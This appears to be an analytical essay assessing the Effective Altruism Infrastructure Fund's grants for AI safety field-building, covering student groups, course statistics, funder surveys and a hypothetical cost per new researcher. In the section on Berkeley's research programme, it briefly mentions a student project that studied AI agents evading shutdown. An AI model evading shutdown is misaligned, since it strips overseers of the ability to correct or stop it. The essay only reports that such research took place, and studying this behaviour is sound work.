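Kravec and DasSarma used the earliest dedicated grant, of $50,000, to set up a cluster of graphics processors, the chips researchers use to train AI models, and to help AI safety researchers run experiments on it. Buck Shlegeris, who evaluated the grant, reported that users seemed to find the service valuable. Shlegeris had also worked with Kravec before and been impressed by Kravec's machine learning skills.

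This is the only one of the six dedicated grants for which the EAIF published reasons, and they rest partly on personal acquaintance. In a small technical field, a manager who has seen someone's work may judge it better than a reference could, but a donor would find that judgement hard to check. The grant also shows how broadly the fund interpreted "infrastructure" in 2021, since a computing cluster supports research directly and would have fitted the LTFF at least as well.

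AI Safety Support helped people start and sustain careers in AI safety. In January 2023 the EAIF paid Emily Grundy, a consultant, $5,930 for 16 days' work helping AI Safety Support evaluate its impact. Longterm Wiki's *16 days of research consulting services to help AI Safety Support (AISS)* (2026) reproduces the database entry. The grant is the only one on the list meant to find out whether field-building works, and it accounts for 4% of the dedicated money.

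### General groups that may have fed AI safety

Some of the fund's largest grants in 2021 went to organisations that probably brought people into AI safety but had broader purposes. Counting these grants in full would greatly overstate the fund's spending on AI safety, but leaving them out would understate it.

Cambridge Effective Altruism received $200,000 at the end of 2021 for office space, full-time staff and people to lead its courses. In explaining the grant, Daniel and colleagues singled out AGI Safety Fundamentals, which Shlegeris thought "very valuable". AI safety was therefore a reason for the grant, but not its stated purpose. Some of the course leaders may have taught AGI Safety Fundamentals, but the grant also paid for a shared office, and there is no obvious way to say how much of that office was for AI safety.

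The same group had received $50,450 earlier that year for the Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative's summer fellowship, in which ten people did research for eight weeks. Shlegeris thought it had gone well, based on survey data and a rough sense of the fellows. Existential risks include engineered pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI, and the published account doesn't give the fellows' research topics.

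The Global Challenges Project, called the Student Career Team until late 2021, is less closely related to AI safety. It advised and helped run EA student groups, and none of the descriptions of its four grants mentions AI. EA Funds' *May 2021* report lists the fund's first two grants to the team: $84,000 for programmes to encourage students into "highly impactful careers", and $55,200 to let university organisers meet in Oxford. The fund gave another $105,318 that summer and $174,000 at the end of the year, for a total of about $418,500. Shlegeris wrote of "solid evidence" that the Oxford summer programme had produced a lot of value, but did not describe it.

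Cambridge and the Global Challenges Project together received about $669,000 in 2021. If 22% of that ended up supporting AI safety, it would equal the total of the six dedicated grants. That share is plausible, because the managers were enthusiastic about AGI Safety Fundamentals and many people in the movement already saw AI as the most important risk. But it is a guess, and it would be wrong to include that money in a total of grants made for AI safety.

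It is also unclear how much of the money for small student groups went to AI safety. Georgia Tech's EA group, whose spring programmes included AGI Safety Fundamentals, got $8,760 to pay two organisers and run six introductory EA courses. Haverford College's group got $9,000 for a semester in which its organiser ran weekly discussions, an introductory course, one-to-one conversations and "an AI student seminar". The seminar might have taken a few hours or most of the term. The fund published no description of the $20,000 it gave Berkeley Good Futures Society in the same period.

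Metaculus, a forecasting website, received $308,043 over the summer of 2021 for staff and prizes. Artificial intelligence was one of the likely subjects for about ten forecasting tournaments, along with biosecurity, animal welfare, climate change and global poverty. Anyone who counted this as AI safety funding would also have to consider the $19,500 that paid for six months of free therapy for five people interested in reducing existential risk. A grant's stated purpose is a better test than its possible effect, because almost everything the EA movement does can be connected to AI safety in some way.

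### Grants since 2024

The last grant in the table dates from December 2023, when the EAIF proposed leaving AI safety groups to the LTFF. Reason's $8,485 grant was split among research at the AI safety centre in Bristol, a mental health project and a research consultancy. The fund's list of grants for the first three months of 2024 does not mention AI safety.

Later grants are harder to trace, but the EAIF seems to have nearly stopped funding individuals to move into AI safety. From mid-June 2023 to March 2024 it gave about $90,000 to individuals who were exploring or changing careers, including $74,000 for the two AI safety stipends. In all of 2024, according to Besceli, it gave individuals $9,000.

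Besceli reported that the fund divided its spending in 2025 much as it had in 2024. If community building for a single cause or career path again received 6% of the total, that would be about $168,000 of the $2.8 million the fund expected to give in 2025, though not necessarily for AI safety. Besceli's five examples of past grants include a mental health programme, a Polish donation website and research on extreme pain, but no AI safety group.

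## What did the funded groups produce?

Most of the public evidence about what the EAIF's AI safety grantees produced comes from the groups' own organisers, who wrote mainly about activity, such as courses and attendance. Activity is the easiest result to count. Research output takes more effort to judge, and members' later careers take years to show. It is hardest to establish what a grant changed that would not have happened anyway.

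### The Berkeley group

The EAIF funded a new AI safety group at Berkeley for the 2022–23 academic year. In spring 2023, a student group called the Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (BASIS) ran a research programme in which 12 researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research and elsewhere worked with 38 participants. BASIS's *Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) at UC Berkeley* (2023) lists the projects. One searched language models for internal features that track truth, another studied AI agents that evade shutdown, and a third was a software project meant to build engineering skills.

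BASIS is very probably the group the EAIF supported, but its account of SPAR doesn't mention EAIF money, so it is unclear whether the grant paid for any of the programme. The account describes SPAR's activities and links to several public research write-ups, but it came out too soon to cover participants' later careers. One of the supervisors, Marius Hobbhahn, founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, but he was already doing safety research when he supervised for SPAR. He told Asya Bergal, for *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), that Apollo would not exist without MATS (formerly SERI MATS).

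BASIS planned to open SPAR to other universities in autumn 2023, together with AI safety clubs at Georgia Tech and Stanford, and Bergal reports that Kairos now runs it as a remote mentoring programme. SPAR is the clearest example of a lasting project from a group the EAIF probably funded. But BASIS took the name and many of the materials from a similar programme at Stanford, and Oxford had one too, so someone else might well have started an intercollegiate version.

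Good Ventures, which funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, also lists $227,000 for BASIS, almost six times what the EAIF gave the two Berkeley groups together. BASIS planned five research projects for autumn 2024, according to Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students' *Fall 2024 Projects* (2024), and has since drafted a policy course with readings from 2025. The EAIF may have helped the group through its first year, but Open Philanthropy deserves more credit for much of what followed.

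### AI safety work in Hungary

The Hungarian organisers published much more. An EAIF grant dated September 2023 helped to pay the staff of BudAI, which appears to be Budapest AI Safety. That group shared staff with EA Hungary and later renamed itself AI Safety Hungary. It described its first months, most of which came before the grant. Thirteen people applied for its weekly course in spring 2023, ten started and seven finished. A hackathon on AI governance drew about 45 sign-ups and 18 attendees, one of whom first learned about AI safety there and later joined the group's staff. The organisers also thanked an "Athraa", presumably Athraa Alezzi, whose internship the EAIF funded that spring.

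EA Hungary and AI Safety Hungary's *Growing together* covers the period from autumn 2023 to the end of 2024. It gives these figures for the AI safety courses:

| Course | Applied | Started | Finished first part | Finished course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023, introductory | 38 | 26 | 18 | 16 |
| Spring 2024, introductory | 72 | 32 | 30 | 17 |
| Spring 2024, advanced | 19 | 14 | 10 | 10 |
| Summer 2024, introductory | 132 | – | 36 | 22 |
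| Autumn 2024, introductory | 136 | 30 | 29 | 14 |

Applications for the autumn course more than tripled in a year, but the number of people who finished it fell from 16 to 14. The groups had been advertising on social media, which brought in people who filled in a short form and did nothing more, as well as 23 AI safety participants whom course leaders later labelled promising.

The first report mentions one member who got into SERI MATS, another who joined AI Safety Camp, and "a couple" who significantly changed career direction. The later report attributes most of the groups' impact to "a small number of highly talented individuals" who moved into full-time roles, but doesn't give their number or roles. The founder, Gergő, keeps a record of how much the group probably influenced each person. He declined to publish it, even in anonymised form, because the information was sensitive and involved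 a lot of guesswork. That is a fair reason in such a small community, but it means outside donors have no record to check.

The organisers counted about 68 times that members attended EA conferences, in person or online, and estimated that about 45 of these would probably not have happened without the groups. However, attending a conference is an activity rather than a result, and the organisers were estimating their own influence.

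They also reported failures. Two attempts to start EA groups at other universities collapsed within about a semester, and lectures brought in few course participants. More seriously, partly for lack of time, the staff did not consistently give promising members the career advice that is meant to help them move from the course to a job.

It is hard to say how much of this the EAIF paid for. According to EA Hungary and AI Safety Hungary, the EAIF funded EA Hungary's salaries, while "EA Funds" funded AI Safety Hungary's, which could mean the LTFF. Open Philanthropy covered AI Safety Hungary's other costs, and Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Hungary* records a $22,450 grant for its seminars, career guidance and support for other local groups. The staff also started Amplify, an advertising agency that worked with about 40 organisations in about its first five months. Amplify may end up mattering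 more than the courses, but the EAIF did not mention it when describing the grant.

### Training for Good, the Oxford bootcamp and AI Safety Support

Three of Training for Good's first five fellows got permanent jobs in EU policy, which Barnes and Zhang present as some evidence that the programme worked. The managers could reasonably take this into account, but the 2023 grant can't have led to those jobs, because the fellows already held them when Training for Good applied for the money. If the jobs resulted from a grant, it was an earlier one, possibly the LTFF's from March 2022 or the much larger sum that the EAIF gave Training for Good that year.

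The record is also a weak basis for a forecast. Three successes among five people are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Training for Good had also picked ambitious graduates, some of whom would probably have found policy jobs anyway. Judging the 2023 grant requires knowing what happened to the eight fellows it paid for, but Barnes and Zhang wrote too early to report what jobs they went on to get.

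The EAIF's records list the Oxford bootcamp's purpose and cost, but no attendance figures or results. Since participants were already in the field, whether they then ran experiments they could not have run before would be a better measure of its success than the number of new entrants.

Emily Grundy's evaluation of AI Safety Support could have supplied better evidence, but the database entry that Longterm Wiki reproduces gives the length and cost of the work without any findings. The entry therefore doesn't show whether AI Safety Support helped anyone into the field. The sixteen days of work would be enough to ask former users what they would otherwise have done, but probably not to find a comparison group of similar people who got no help.

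### What the EAIF offered

The EAIF's managers sometimes quantified a grant's effects. When they subsidised an office in Amsterdam, they noted 735 visits and 16 events, valued an hour of work there at €50, and estimated that the office would produce about €30,000 of impact. They added that the connections made there had not yet led to any success they found fully convincing. The fund does not seem to have published a similar calculation for an AI safety group.

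When a reader asked in 2024 whether the EAIF would evaluate its past grants, one of its managers answered that this should "probably be in our next post" and said the team was spending much of its time reflecting on what had gone well and badly. No payout report has followed. The manager also pointed to Open Philanthropy's most recent survey of people working on catastrophic risks, but acknowledged that it did not replace evaluations of the EAIF's own grants.

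### Surveys of people who entered the field

Open Philanthropy ran such surveys in 2020 and 2023, and the manager very probably meant the 2023 one. The 2020 survey is better documented. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people, offered each $200, and got 217 responses, a rate of about 89%. Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the funder or its advisers knew most of those invited and expected them to do especially valuable work.

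Respondents rated which influences had most increased the good they expected to do. University groups received 65–75% of the credit given to all EA groups, and the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received 40–55%. But groups and discussion platforms together received only 10–20% of the credit across all the influences surveyed, far less than organisations such as 80,000 Hours. Rose also notes that a fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups they credited, and people willing to start a group were presumably already keen. Most of the effects date from 2015 to 2018, so the survey could inform the EAIF's grants from 2021 onwards but can't measure what those grants achieved.

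The 2023 survey is closer in time, since it mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022. Bergal reports that when respondents were asked to name, without prompts, the four most important influences on their careers, 82 of 329 (25%) named a university group, more than named any other influence. Seven named the Global Challenges Project, which the EAIF had funded in 2021, and seven named MLAB or a sister course.

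Bergal lists several problems with these figures. Her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do this kind of recruitment. Respondents also knew which funder was asking and may have thought first of projects it paid for. Bergal gives no response rate. The table doesn't separate AI safety groups from general EA groups, and she thinks that before 2023 many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism than do now.

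The larger problem is that both surveys start with people who stayed. Rose says the 2020 survey captured very little about people who started towards this work and then gave it up. The 82 respondents in 2023 might be a large or tiny share of everyone who had passed through such groups, so nobody can calculate a group's success rate or cost per success from these figures.

Others have nonetheless used the 2023 survey as general evidence that field-building works. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites the survey's finding that about 60% of respondents named a specific field-building project. The group that ran the survey funds 80,000 Hours, which came second in the results, so 80,000 Hours' endorsement adds little independent support.

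The individual stories Bergal collected are more informative about how groups influence people, though she says she partly cherry-picked them. Adam Kaufman joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety club and met Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, at a club retreat. He then went through MATS and now works at Redwood, which is almost exactly the path funders had hoped for. He thinks the club was "fairly counterfactual" for him. Catherine Brewer, who now works for Coefficient Giving, says friends in Oxford who were thinking about AI safety may have led her to take it seriously about six months sooner. She later attended the Cambridge summer fellowship, which the EAIF funded in 2021, but she doesn't say which year she attended.

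### A hypothetical cost per entrant

Suppose that half of the $39,000 for the two Berkeley groups, or $19,500, supported AI safety, and that two members later entered the field. If there was a 25% chance that each of them would not have done so without the group, the expected number of additional entrants is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, and the cost per additional entrant is $19,500 ÷ 0.5 = $39,000. If the chance was only 10%, the expected number is 0.2 and the cost is $97,500.

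Only the $39,000 comes from the EAIF's records. The other numbers are invented, and the cost per additional entrant depends heavily on the percentage, which is the hardest to know. An additional entrant costs less than $46,000 at 25% but more than $92,000 at 10%. For comparison, the EAIF gave one person $46,000 for three months of study, which may or may not have produced an additional researcher.

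Brewer's story suggests another way to estimate the cost. If the group only brought each of the two people into the field six months early, the $19,500 bought one extra year of work. Whether that is a good price depends on how useful a beginner's year is. Both estimates leave out volunteers' time and other funders' money, so the true cost would be higher.

### Recruitment and independent thinking

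Some of the criticism of these groups came from within the EAIF. In Parikh and Zhang's plan for the fund, Parikh wrote that EA had moved towards "a recruitment-focused approach" and away from nurturing a community, and had lost something special as a result. Parikh hoped to support EA groups at leading universities, preferably those that did more than channel their members into longtermist work or AI safety. But Parikh also said that a more recruitment-focused movement might be better for the world.

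The groups used similar language. BASIS wrote that a primary goal of university alignment groups was "to produce counterfactual alignment researchers", and called introductory courses the top of a funnel. An organiser with that goal has a reason to steer discussions towards one answer. By that measure, a student who studies the arguments carefully and decides to work on something else counts as a failure, even if the group taught them to think well. In the comments on Bergal's post, one reader described meeting dozens of people who seemed to feel pressure to work on AI regardless of their skills and interests.

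There is little evidence either way on whether such groups encourage independent thinking. Brewer became interested in AI safety by arguing about it with friends from Oxford's EA group, which sounds like independent thinking. But people who found such groups dogmatic and left would rarely appear in either survey.

Defenders of small grants can reply that each one is a cheap test, and that a few large successes can make up for many failures. The EAIF sometimes reasoned this way. In early 2024 it gave about $7,700 for two animated videos that its managers doubted would be cost-effective, mainly to find out whether they were wrong. Tom Barnes likewise thought the results of career-change grants were "highly heavy-tailed", meaning that a few recipients account for most of the benefit.

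Open Philanthropy's first survey only partly supports this reply. Before running it, Rose thought it plausible that a few efforts would be more than 100 times as influential as the rest, but influence was spread much more evenly. Four universities did dominate among the groups, though they also had some of the oldest ones. A grant also works as a test only if somebody records the result, and nobody seems to have done so publicly for most of the EAIF's AI safety grants. Nor does the reply answer the original criticism, because a group can cost little and still teach its members to defer.

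Another risk is that recruits end up making AI more capable instead of safer. A commenter from MATS answered that its alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in capabilities jobs by eight to one. Another reader objected that earlier efforts to recruit people to work on AI risk had loosely led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so had probably done more harm than good. Bergal replied that anyone who blames the movement for those companies should also credit it with the wider concern about catastrophic risks, and that without the movement the world would be facing those risks "more blindly". The MATS figure is reassuring, but it covers only MATS, and none of the groups the EAIF funded has published a comparable one.
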